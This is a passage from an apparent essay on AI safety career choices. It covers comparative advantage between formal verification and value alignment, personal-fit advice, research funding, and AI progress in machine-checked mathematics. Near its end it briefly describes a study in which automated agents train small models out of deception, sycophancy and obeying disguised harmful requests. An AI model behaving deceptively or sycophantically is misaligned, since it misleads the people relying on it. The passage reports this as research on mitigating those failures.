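Sorting also hides what people could produce in another field. Ana produces 9 units in formal methods and would lose 6 by moving to values work, while Ben produces 5 in values work and would gain 1 by moving to formal methods. An observer who sees only their current output might wrongly conclude that moving between the fields changes a person's output by 4. Williams makes the same point about wages, where the gap between two occupations partly reflects who chose them.

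Real labour markets don't always sort people by ability. Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019) study how talent was allocated between 1960 and 2010, using a version of Roy's model that adds forces, such as discrimination, that lead people into occupations where they lack a comparative advantage. 80,000 Hours also points out that people doing altruistic work can't rely on prices to coordinate.

### Trading places

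So far Ana and Ben have agreed about w. Melchin argues that people who disagree about priorities can also gain if each works where they fit best, even if they rank that cause lower. She was writing for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. In her example, Allison thinks animal suffering is the most important problem but has a doctorate in machine learning. Bettina thinks AI is far more important but is trained in economics and has campaigned for farm animals. Melchin says they would achieve more by working on each other's causes, whichever cause matters more.

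To check the argument, suppose Ana thinks values work is worth four times as much as formal work, Ben thinks it is worth half as much, and both fields have plenty of posts. If they choose for themselves, Ana works on values (4 × 3 = 12, which is more than 9) and Ben works on proofs. The table shows what happens if one or both of them switch to the field they rank lower.

| Who switches | Formal work | Values work | Total by Ana's ranking | Total by Ben's ranking |
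|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 3 | 18 | 7.5 |
| Both | 9 | 5 | 29 | 11.5 |
| Only Ana | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Only Ben | 0 | 8 | 32 | 4 |

If both researchers switch, more formal work and more values work will get done than before, so both should be pleased without having to settle their disagreement first.

Unfortunately, each would be happier still if the other switched and they didn't. If Ben moves to values, Ana gets 32 by staying there and 29 by switching as agreed. If Ben stays put, she gets 18 by staying and 15 by switching. Each is better off staying whatever the other does, so neither moves without a commitment. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Melchin suspects that effective altruists are in this situation, avoiding causes they rank lower because they expect everybody else to do the same.

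She proposes changing the norm so that people get credit for working on a cause that isn't their first choice and are more open about doing so. She also suggests explicit trades, though she thinks these are probably impractical in most cases. An easier arrangement would be for a donor to compensate the cause that somebody leaves. Commenters objected that monthly payments may run out after the researcher has already changed careers, while a single payment gives the researcher little reason to stay.

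Careers are also hard to reverse. Someone who gives up meat in exchange for another person's donations can start eating it again when the donations stop. But if Ben abandons the deal after five years, Ana has spent those years not learning the work she thinks matters most. One commenter therefore advises looking for trades that both sides would find about equally hard to leave. The danger is greatest when one person has gained widely useful skills and the other has become an expert in a field they don't care about.

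A one-sided move, made in the hope that somebody will reciprocate, is worse, lowering Ana's total in the table from 18 to 15. Another commenter adds that working on a cause also makes it look more important to others. Ana's switch might persuade newcomers that formal methods deserve priority, the opposite of what she believes. That commenter would accept only explicit, two-sided trades on good terms, and the table supports this advice.

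Weak motivation is a less serious problem in this example. If Ana and Ben each lose some of their output because they don't believe in the job, the trade still benefits both of them as long as the loss is below about 35 per cent. Above that, Ben would rather have stayed with proofs, and above 38 per cent Ana would rather have stayed with values. Still, some people may lose that much. One commenter had struggled for motivation in public health despite finding it valuable. They later worked on biological risks because of comparative advantage, although they thought AI was the bigger danger, and they expected trades to be easier within a broad cause than between causes. Formal methods and value alignment are both attempts to make AI safe, so this is mildly encouraging for Ana and Ben.

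Researchers could try to make themselves believe in their new field, but this is risky because their job may be to judge whether the field's assumptions are true. The risk seems greater for Ben than for Ana, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what Ana thinks of formal methods, while a philosopher who has talked himself into caring about value extrapolation may judge its theories too leniently.

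Ana and Ben might also do better by trying to persuade each other than by trading. If values work is worth four times as much and Ana convinces Ben, they can both work on it and produce 32, which beats the 29 from trading. If Ben is right and convinces Ana, they produce 15 by his ranking instead of 11.5. Trading is better when neither can persuade the other, which may be fairly clear after a few years of trying.

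### Whom to compare oneself with

A third person, Chloe, is a moral philosopher who would produce 1 in formal work and 8 in values work. If she and Ben were the only candidates for one post in each field, he should take the formal one, because their total output would be 14 (6 + 8) instead of 6 (5 + 1). Ben's comparative advantage is therefore in formal work relative to Chloe, although it is in values work relative to Ana.

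If all three are available and there are three posts, with at least one in each field, Ana should work on proofs and Chloe on values, whatever w is, and Ben should take the remaining post. If w is above 1.2, a funder who can choose the field of Ben's post should make it a values post. The ranking affects only what Ben does.

People disagree about which group to use for such comparisons. Melchin recommends the effective altruism community, because she wants to allocate that community's talent, except for roles that outsiders already fill well. Comparing people only within the community can make a common skill look rare, or a rare one look common. 80,000 Hours notes that the community has far more philosophers than the general population, so Ben's philosophy would stand out less there than almost anywhere else. Greg Lewis, a doctor who had decided he could have more impact outside clinical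 medicine, concluded that he probably had a comparative advantage in research on biological risks, because few of the community's researchers were doctors. Both Melchin and 80,000 Hours warn against comparing oneself only with friends. If all Ben's friends are logicians, he may wrongly conclude that his skill in logic is ordinary.

Wei Dai's *Counterintuitive Comparative Advantage* (2018) considers the wider economy instead. Dai chose programming over philosophy as a student and turned out to be "a pretty good programmer, and a terrible philosopher". But nearly everyone else is even worse at philosophy, and some philosophical questions may be very important, so philosophy might have been the better career. Dai adds that being among the first to notice a problem is an even bigger source of comparative advantage, since people can't solve a problem they don't know exists. That could apply to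 value extrapolation.

In reply, Ben Pace wrote that he never used comparative advantage for long-term decisions, and that the career plans his friends justified by it had tended not to seem good to him. He preferred projects that excite people and give them quick feedback. Dai thought this was close to the post's own message, to be careful with the idea. Pace's advice would tend to favour proofs, where feedback comes sooner.

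Comparative advantage can also change as new people join. Suppose Ben takes the values post because Ana is the only other candidate, and Chloe arrives five years later, when his logic is rusty. He might have done better to stay with proofs. A commenter on Melchin's post used a similar case to argue that people should consider their comparative advantage over a whole career. Another replied that the early years count too, and in this case somebody would at least have been doing the values work before Chloe came. 80,000 Hours expects a growing community to become more like the general population, which is a reason to learn skills that are rare in the wider world.

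The right group for Ben to compare himself with probably depends on the decision. When he applies for a vacancy, he should compare himself with the other likely applicants and consider what they would do if he got the job. Everyone else's skill at ethics hardly matters, because they won't change jobs in response to his choice. When he chooses a doctorate that will shape the next thirty years, he can't know who his colleagues will be, and the world as a whole is a better guide to them than the people he knows now.

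## How career advice weighs personal fit against rankings of research agendas

Ben's choice between a job in formal methods and one in value alignment depends on how much each agenda matters and how good he would be at each job. Few career advisers would dispute that, but they differ about which to estimate first and how far a good fit can make up for a less important agenda.

### Impact multiplied by fit

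80,000 Hours starts with the problem and then adjusts for the person. Todd, its co-founder, gave the formula in 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* (2021):

total impact = (average impact of option) × (personal fit)

Someone who is averagely productive in a job has a fit of 1. Suppose our proof engineer is twice as productive as a typical proof engineer, but would be only 0.8 times as productive as a typical values researcher. Her transfer rate is then 0.8/2, or 0.4. Even if retraining took no time, she should move only if values work were worth more than 2.5 times as much as formal work.

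Todd's main evidence that fit matters so much is that output is very unequal. He quotes a study of expert performance in which the most prolific 10 per cent of workers typically made about half of all contributions, and the least productive half made about 15 per cent. Per person, the top tenth therefore produced about five times the average and the bottom half 0.3 times, a ratio of about 17. Even if values work were three times as valuable as formal work, that difference seems small by comparison. Todd concludes that once people have found some promising paths, fit is often the most important factor in choosing between them.

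That comparison undervalues the ranking, because the factor of 17 describes what people actually produced, which depended partly on luck. Two equally good researchers can pick equally promising questions, and one question may turn out to be far easier. When our engineer chooses a field, she can act only on the predictable part of her future output.

### How well anyone can predict fit

*How to find the right career for you*, from 80,000 Hours' current career guide, still multiplies impact by fit but gives lower estimates of how well job performance can be predicted. In 2021 Todd put the correlation between the best predictors and job performance at 0.5 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance. The current guide gives 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.33 for work samples.

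As a rough calculation, suppose the logarithm of output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.28, so that the top 10 per cent of people produce half of all output. A candidate takes one test for proof work and another for values work. She scores one standard deviation above average on the first, beating 84 per cent of people, but one below average on the second, beating only 16 per cent. If each test has a correlation of r with the logarithm of output in its field, her expected fit for proof work is e^(2 × 1.28 × r) times her expected fit for values work.

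| Correlation of tests with output | Expected fit in proofs divided by expected fit in values work |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.8 |
| 0.50 | 3.6 |
| 0.65 | 5.3 |
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 13 |

If values work is worth three times as much as formal work, she should choose formal work at a correlation of 0.5 or more. At 0.4 she should narrowly choose values work, despite having done so much better on the test for formal work. Fit is therefore a weaker argument against a ranking than it was on the 2021 figures, although 80,000 Hours still says that it matters more than people think. The calculation is crude because the correlations come from employers' tests for all kinds of jobs and cover only the first couple of years, and predictions over a whole career are probably less accurate.

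Our engineer's ten years of work in formal methods are better evidence of her fit there than a test would be, though her record may slightly overstate it. 80,000 Hours mentions a study of star investment analysts who tended to fall in the industry rankings after another firm poached them, which suggests that their old teams deserved part of the credit. Most of her uncertainty, however, is about her fit in values work.

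The engineer shouldn't rely on intuition to decide. According to 80,000 Hours, intuition works badly when results are slow to arrive, there are few chances to practise, and the environment keeps changing. She has had plenty of feedback on her hunches about proofs, but none on her hunches about whether she would make a good moral philosopher.

80,000 Hours recommends that a researcher test her fit for a field in steps, starting with those that take the least time. She would read for a few hours, then talk to people in the field, then spend one to four weeks on a project, and only then commit for between two months and two years. She could also apply for jobs to see which she gets, or ask at least five experts to predict how she would do and average their answers.

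As a short project, she might write a critique of a proposed definition of harm and send it to five moral philosophers. This would show whether she can find a definition's weak points, which she can probably do already. It would be much weaker evidence of whether she could produce a better theory of harm, and the philosophers might well disagree about that. Short tests like this are still worth doing, but they give her the least information about the part of the job that is most unfamiliar to her.

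Employers misjudge fit too. One headhunting firm reported that about 40 per cent of the senior people it placed left within 18 months. Employers can also be wrong about people they turn away. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had spent more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, before moving towards AI. Several people told the commenter that former government employees were too rigid for the field, and the commenter replied that public health workers constantly make decisions about new problems without enough information. A proof engineer could meet the same prejudice if an interviewer assumes that people who like proofs can't cope with vague questions.

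### Starting from aptitudes

Some advice starts instead with aptitudes, the kinds of work a person could become unusually good at, and looks for the best use of them later. Todd's article recommends an interview with Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes. It also describes Isabelle Boemeke, who began as a fashion model, a career she would not have chosen from a ranking of problems. Experts later told her that tackling climate change required nuclear energy but that they were afraid to promote something so unpopular, so she used her social media following to promote it.

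One reason to start with personal fit is the belief that people within a line of work differ more from one another than lines of work do. Another is that performance is easier to observe than importance. An engineer's colleagues can tell within a year or two whether her proofs are any good, but she may never find out whether formal methods was the right agenda.

A person's aptitudes also tend to last longer than rankings of agendas. Suppose one of three agendas will turn out to be worth 3 units an hour and the other two 1 unit each, but nobody yet knows which. A specialist who can work on only one will average (3 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 1.67 units. Somebody whose skill is useful in all three can wait until the best one is clear and then work on it. She does better than the specialist if she is at least 56 per cent as productive as the specialist would be on the same agenda. This argument is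 weaker if time is short, because the best agenda may not become clear soon enough.

Our engineer's most transferable aptitude is probably spotting cases that break a definition. An adviser who focuses on aptitudes would tell her to get even better at this and worry less about which agenda ranks highest.

Advice to weigh personal fit can give people an excuse to carry on as they are. An engineer who enjoys proofs can always say that proofs suit her, even if her project would not improve safety. Multiplying fit by the value of the project gives the right answer here, because an excellent fit with a worthless project still produces nothing. If she is five times as productive as average on a project worth 0.1, she contributes 0.5, while an average person on a project worth 1 contributes 1.

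Defenders of fit can reply that people rarely do good work for decades on something that bores them, so pushing them towards the top of a ranking may achieve little, and the ranking has to allow for the chance that they give up. Todd mostly avoids this problem by telling people to find several high-impact paths first and to use fit only to choose among them. That order seems better for a newcomer. An established specialist may have so few realistic paths that the order hardly matters.

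The current guide overstates the importance of fit when it says that 80,000 Hours would "never recommend taking a high-impact job that you'd be bad at". By the organisation's own formula, a job worth 10 at a fit of 0.3 beats a job worth 1 at a fit of 2. "Never" would be justified only if bad work always did harm or a weak candidate always kept out a better one. Both can happen in AI safety, for example if engineers rely on a careless definition of harm, but neither happens every time.

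### Ranking areas within AI safety

80,000 Hours mostly ranks whole problems, such as AI risk. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, ranked areas within AI research in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). By existential safety he means preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad as human extinction. He wrote for students and established AI researchers who were thinking of changing area, and scored ten areas out of ten, calling the scores "entirely subjective". Six of the areas are most relevant here.

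| Area | What researchers in it do | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Interpretability | Make the reasoning of AI systems understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Design algorithms that turn individuals' views into group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 |
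| Human–robot interaction | Study and improve how people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Define agency and prove theorems about decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Preference learning | Learn what people prefer in a form that can guide an AI system | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Critch's list includes neither formal verification nor value extrapolation, so it does not rank the two fields our engineer is choosing between. The areas closest to value extrapolation have very different scores for helpfulness. Learning one person's preferences gets 1, while combining many people's preferences gets 7. Anyone who takes the list to support putting values first would have to say which kind of work on values they mean.

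Critch gives preference learning a low score because he scores an area by how people are likely to use its results, not by what a well-meaning researcher intends. He expects companies to use preference learning mainly to model consumers well enough to sell them things. He also thinks progress in alignment generally brings forward the release of powerful systems, which leaves less time to agree on treaties about them.

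In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended the usual argument for alignment, that if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do, the systems are less likely to do something nobody wants. He also questioned Critch's view of research on reliability in unfamiliar conditions, which Critch had scored 1 for helpfulness. Christiano suggested that companies might weigh reliability against speed, in which case better methods would make the released systems more reliable. Critch answered that reliability dominates release decisions, so better methods mostly lead to earlier releases. A low score for a whole area can therefore depend on a belief about how companies decide when to release a product, which a researcher choosing an area may have no way to check.

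The scores are also averages over everything that researchers might do in an area. Agent foundations gets only 3 for helpfulness because others could easily misuse the results, but Critch writes that targeted contributions there could be extremely helpful. A researcher who can pick the right project should give that score less weight than one who would take whatever project is available.

The engineer cannot multiply Critch's scores by her fit, because Critch never says that an 8 is worth eight times a 1. If the scores were ratios, a researcher who moved from preference learning to interpretability would do as much good with an eighth of her productivity. Critch also keeps helpfulness, educational value and neglect separate, and gives no score for personal fit.

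Critch thinks the world would be better off if most AI researchers switched to human–robot interaction, because it would force them to think about real people more often. He also calls interpretability a "robustly safe and valuable career move" for up-and-coming AI researchers, though he expected it to be much less neglected by 2030. Christiano thought much of the work Critch wanted from computational social choice amounted to improving institutions, and doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do that.

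### Averaging over uncertain rankings

Someone who finds both Critch and Christiano fairly persuasive may end up with probabilities instead of a ranking of research agendas. For example, an engineer might think there is a 60 per cent chance that an hour of values work is worth three hours of formal work, and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth only a third of an hour of formal work.

If she counts in hours of formal work, values work is worth on average:

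0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1.93

So values work looks nearly twice as good. But she could equally count in hours of values work, in which case formal work is worth on average:

0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.4

Now formal work looks 40 per cent better. Both calculations use the same beliefs about the ratio, so at least one calculation must be wrong.

The same thing happens in the two-envelopes problem. You hold one of two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain twice as much as yours or half as much, which averages 1.25 times your amount, so you should apparently swap. By the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat "your amount" as one fixed sum. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, you either hold £10 and gain £10 by swapping, or hold £20 and lose £10, so on average you gain nothing.

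Our engineer made the same mistake by assuming that an hour of formal work is worth the same whichever possibility is true, which may well be wrong. Perhaps nobody knows what to prove in the first case, so values work is worth more there. In the second, perhaps simple specifications are enough and every proof makes some system safer, so values work is worth less. An hour of formal work would then achieve much more in the second case.

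To compare the fields, she needs a unit that means the same thing in both cases, such as reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Let an hour of formal work be worth 1 unit in the first case and x units in the second.

| | Formal work | Values work |
|---|---|---|
| Values work worth three times as much (60%) | 1 | 3 |
| Values work worth a third as much (40%) | x | x/3 |
| Average | 0.6 + 0.4x | 1.8 + 0.13x |

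Values work has the higher average if x is below 4.5, and formal work does if x is above 4.5. Her first calculation assumed that x was 1. Her second assumed that an hour of values work was worth the same in both cases, which makes x equal to 9. At that value, formal work averages 4.2 and values work averages 3, which gives the ratio of 1.4. Both calculations were correct for the values of x they used, but she hadn't noticed that she was choosing a value for x.

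She could avoid the contradiction by taking a geometric average of the ratios, which gives 3^0.6 × (1/3)^0.4, or about 1.25 in favour of values work whichever unit she uses. But the geometric average favours values work even when x is 9 and formal work would do 40 per cent more good on average, because it ignores how much is at stake in each case, which she needs to know.

Once she has a value for x, she can include her fit. Of the two figures she tried for x, 1 is more favourable to values work. It makes values work worth 1.93 times as much as formal work, so with no retraining she would need a transfer rate above 0.52 to justify moving. If she had ten years left and spent two of them retraining, she would need about 0.65, which is above the pivot study's most favourable estimate of 0.60. A student with the same beliefs and no old skills to lose should choose values work, assuming she would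 be equally good at both.

### What the guides tell each kind of specialist

Theoretical research is one of two ways into alignment for a proof engineer. In *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours expects it to suit her if she has a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Many people in this field spend much of their time proving theorems. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that did such work, was open to hiring people with no research background, and looked for experience of proving theorems or formalising concepts, among other things. She could keep most of her method in theoretical research, but it has fewer jobs.

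The other way in is through programming. 80,000 Hours says that strong software engineers could apply for empirical roles immediately, even without a background in machine learning, though that background helps. This would be a change of method, since the engineer would be running experiments on models.

The article's most concrete advice is for machine-learning engineers. It quotes a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which was probably interested in interviewing anyone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. An Anthropic hiring manager wanted to interview people who could add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library with a few weeks' work. Someone who can do either has little reason to switch research methods.

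The moral philosopher fares worst, because 80,000 Hours asks for a quantitative background and probably some programming, and says that even the more conceptual research tends to use formal frameworks. A philosopher who works on decision theory could probably meet these requirements, but one whose arguments contain no mathematics would have to retrain or look for another kind of role. Todd's more recent advice is more encouraging. In Qureshi's summary, people don't need to be technical to help, because AI risk involves much more than the technical problem of alignment. 80,000 Hours now thinks most of the very best ways to have an impact involve helping advanced AI go well, but still doesn't think everyone should work on AI.

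The guides sometimes encourage people to change methods. 80,000 Hours encourages software engineers and other quantitative people to learn machine learning, and Critch would like AI researchers to study how people interact with machines. Neither suggests that people move between proof engineering and moral philosophy.

Todd's recent advice also includes a plan for moving into AI risk work within months, and 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year. These timelines are plausible for people who can keep using most of their existing methods, but they are a poor guide to how long our engineer would need to become useful at moral theory.

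### Talent gaps and training programmes

Advice about what a field needs can mislead people about their own chances of finding work in it. Some applicants heard that effective altruist organisations had "talent gaps" and thought this meant any capable person could easily get a job there. Many of them were then rejected repeatedly. The usual explanation is that the gaps were in particular skills, so dozens of able people could compete for one post while another stayed empty. That is reasonable, but the phrase "talent gaps" doesn't suggest it. 80,000 Hours now says on the same page that AI safety has a strong need for skilled researchers and engineers, and that jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers.

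Our engineer should therefore ask whether people with her skills are in short supply. The answer may be quite different for proof engineers, moral philosophers and people who can do either kind of work.

In *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020), an interview recorded in 2019, Todd said that people focused too much on the organisation's rankings, which were only "ways to help you brainstorm". He wanted them to go on to consider their fit and circumstances, including good options that weren't on the list. He was right that no list can be best for everyone. But readers understandably treat a numbered list as a ranking, and the list is much easier to remember than the decision process meant to follow it.

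Critics also complain that training programmes steer people towards research. Most are designed to produce researchers, so newcomers conclude that research is the only way in. People who would have been better at running organisations or talking to governments are filtered out or never apply. Those who are admitted may later end up in such jobs, although the programmes selected them for research. Some people who hire for these jobs reply that it is easier to teach a researcher to manage than to teach a manager enough about the technical work to set priorities.

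The reply is convincing for somebody who leads a team of proof engineers, but less so for somebody who organises a fellowship or raises money. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* supports the critics on this point. It describes the work of developing talent and infrastructure as badly neglected, partly because many qualified people do direct work instead, which makes some of the most promising roles hard to fill. Ben might do more good by running a programme for other people than by choosing either agenda, but a ranking of research agendas alone would leave out that option.

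### Whether advice changes careers

All this matters only if people act on career advice, and Todd has one early piece of evidence that they do. He and William MacAskill gave their first lecture on choosing a career in early 2011, to just over 20 people. Todd estimates that about six of them made fairly big changes to their careers over the following years because of it. One joined 80,000 Hours. Another pledged to give away everything she earned above roughly £25,000, and later moved to a senior administrative job at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford.

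Six out of twenty-odd is a remarkable result for one lecture, but it is probably not typical, since Todd calls the lecture the most successful they ever gave. The people who came were already interested in doing good with their careers, and some might have changed direction anyway. Todd was also judging the effect of his own lecture years later. None of the changes he describes involved a specialist taking up a new research method.

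If more suitable people asked for career advice than advisers could see, the advisers could run a better test by choosing among them by lottery and comparing everyone's careers a few years later. If 10 per cent of people made a big change without advice and 15 per cent did with it, the study would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Changes of method among established researchers are probably much rarer, so a study of those would need to be even larger.

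Advice may have more effect on people who have not yet specialised. One of the readers who thanked Critch for his list was an undergraduate looking for a thesis topic in AI safety.

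## Newcomers, funding and AI labour as the movable part of research

An undergraduate looking for a thesis topic has no specialist skills to give up. If enough students choose value alignment, the mix of research changes without any expert having to switch methods. Funding and AI labour can also move between the fields, so ranking research agendas can be useful even if experts in Lean would do poor work in moral philosophy.

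### How quickly newcomers change the mix

Suppose 50 people work on formal methods and 50 on value alignment, a tenth of each group leaves every year, and 20 newcomers arrive every year. If all the newcomers go into value alignment, its share of the workforce rises from 50 to 76 per cent in four years, even though nobody has switched fields. If only ten arrive each year, just enough to replace those who leave, the share still reaches 67 per cent.

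These figures are headcounts and don't measure output. A newcomer with a first degree may need four years or more to complete a doctorate in moral philosophy, so the first newcomers would only be finishing at the end of the four years. Newcomers also don't all go where they would be most useful. After the Soviet influx, the share of American mathematicians who started in the crowded fields fell by only about seven percentage points.

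Hiring people who already have the right method but have never worked on AI is a faster way to change the mix. A moral philosopher who has spent her career on promises and consent can start criticising definitions of harm within months, because she keeps her method and changes only the problem she works on. The same is true of someone who verifies computer chips. This is probably the best version of the reply when time is short, since it needs neither retraining nor new doctorates.

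Students who start from scratch now run a new risk that AI will solve their problem before they do, and mathematicians already face it. Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, had spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting an AI system's proof of a conjecture when OpenAI published a proof of the same conjecture. He posted his own paper four hours later. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) tells his story and describes a worse position, that of a young mathematician whose topic may or may not be closed because nobody has yet checked the AI's proof. A student who picks a narrow topic in formal methods today could be in the same position well before she finishes, by which time she would also have a specialism to lose.

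### What money buys when experts are few

A funder who doesn't want to wait for students can offer more money for experts. But most research spending goes on salaries, so if higher pay attracts few extra researchers (what economists call inelastic supply), much of the new money goes to raising the pay of the people already there.

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used US wage data to show that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in specialisms close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well such spending works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. A programme estimated to have produced 100 units of research would then have produced between 67 and 77.

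He also found that the spending crowded out other research, because firms without government money had to pay the higher salaries too. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, an article on his work, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get the same rises. That makes it less likely that pay was going up for all engineers.

Suppose a funder doubles a small field's budget, all of which goes on pay, and everyone in the field earns the same. The elasticity of supply is roughly the percentage by which research hours rise when pay rises by one per cent.

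| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | Rise in research hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74% | 15% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 15% | 74% |

If the elasticity is 0.25, doubling the funding buys only 15 per cent more research. Some of the extra hours may also come from a group that was verifying operating systems, which is a loss if that work was also making AI systems safer.

Goolsbee's finding may not fully carry over, though. The US government paid for a large fraction of all research in the country, so its spending could affect pay nationally. A funder hiring twenty moral philosophers can recruit from a whole discipline and will hardly affect what philosophers earn. People who can write long Isabelle proofs are much scarcer, so the same money would probably buy more extra hours of philosophy than of proof.

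Supply is also likely to be more elastic over ten years than over one, because higher pay attracts students. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, considers the resulting choice between paying for more scientists and paying for more of their work. For formal methods, paying for more scientists could mean funding doctoral places and time for senior people to supervise. This would do more than bigger grants for existing teams but would take years to have an effect. Higher pay can also be worthwhile for the funder if it stops a good proof engineer from leaving for a bank, because that engineer's research would otherwise be lost.

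### A specification written by two people

Another way to avoid retraining is to put a philosopher and a proof engineer in the same room. Imagine that they are writing a specification for a machine that dispenses medicine in a care home, starting from the rule that it must never give a dose the patient has refused. The engineer writes:

*If the machine gives a dose at time t, the patient has not refused that medicine before t.*

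The philosopher notices that a patient who refuses on Monday and changes her mind on Tuesday can never have the medicine again. The engineer rewrites the rule so that only the latest answer counts. But now a patient who has never been able to answer gets every dose, because she has never refused, so they agree to require a yes. The engineer then adds a second rule, that the machine must always give life-saving doses on time. Her software finds that no machine could obey both rules when a patient refuses a life-saving dose, but it cannot determine which rule should give way. The philosopher has views on which one should, and can say what she would need to know about the patient's state of mind.

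The engineer and the philosopher have not learned each other's methods, but they have to spend time explaining their work to each other. Suppose the job needs a year of proof work and a year of philosophy. If each of them spends a fifth of their time on explanations, the job takes 2.5 person-years. The engineer alone, with a transfer rate of 0.45 for the philosophy, would need 3.2 years, not counting any retraining. The team needs less labour unless explanations take up more than about 38 per cent of their time.

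Mixed teams help less in a field that is short of philosophers, because every team needs one. They also introduce a new kind of mistake, in which the philosopher approves an English sentence but the proof is about a formula that means something different. She can't spot the difference because she doesn't read Isabelle, and the engineer may not notice it either, thinking the wording is settled. A sensible precaution is for the engineer to show the philosopher specific cases that the formula allows or forbids, such as the patient who has never answered, and ask whether each result is acceptable.

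### What AI systems now do in machine-checked proof

AI systems can move between formal methods and value alignment more easily than human researchers can. The same model can write Lean proofs and run experiments on another model without retraining. It may not be equally useful for both, and AI's recent gains are easiest to see in mathematics.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a set of mathematical results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, and the results filled 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. This is roughly one group for every eleven problems, and some groups contain only partial progress. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a subscription version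 of OpenAI's chatbot.

Lean had checked about 42 per cent of the main results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about the majority that Lean has not checked. The seventeen withdrawn or revised manuscripts are only those in which somebody had already found a fault, so the total number of errors could be higher.

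The human share of the work also seems to be shrinking. In OpenAI's earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model supplied the arguments, and staff helped prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean proofs. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper in the October release came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

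Later that month OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves concentrate, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems must take to solve. A Lean version of each proof followed a day later, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*. Three outside computer scientists are still leading a review of the disproof. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but people also want to know whether the formal statement is the one they care about and why it is true.

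The difference between a Lean proof and the proof people read has already caused confusion. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that they do not match. For example, OpenAI's paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker.

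They illustrate the danger with a school-level example. Somebody claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true but the factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the supposed factors give −1. When a user asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might well believe that the faulty argument had been confirmed.

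Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does establish a solution. OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in every case. Such a result concerns the worst possible texts, so it doesn't show that an AI system or a careful reader will fail on ordinary ones.

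A mismatch between the formal specification and the rule that the philosopher approved would matter for safety, but a mismatch between two valid proofs may not matter much. If Lean verifies that the medicine dispenser obeys its specification, nobody on the ward needs to know which proof it checked. Mathematicians have some protection against the first kind of mismatch because the statement of a famous theorem is usually short and many people know what it should be. A specification of harm would be long, and the people who wrote it might be the only ones who had ever read it closely.

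### What AI systems now do in alignment research

The best recent evidence on alignment comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one processor, and saw its score and those of the other agents' methods.

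Each test was scored by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 scored a half. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one score is zero, so an agent could not make up for a lack of improvement on one test by excelling at another. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and banned agents from copying a stronger model's answers.

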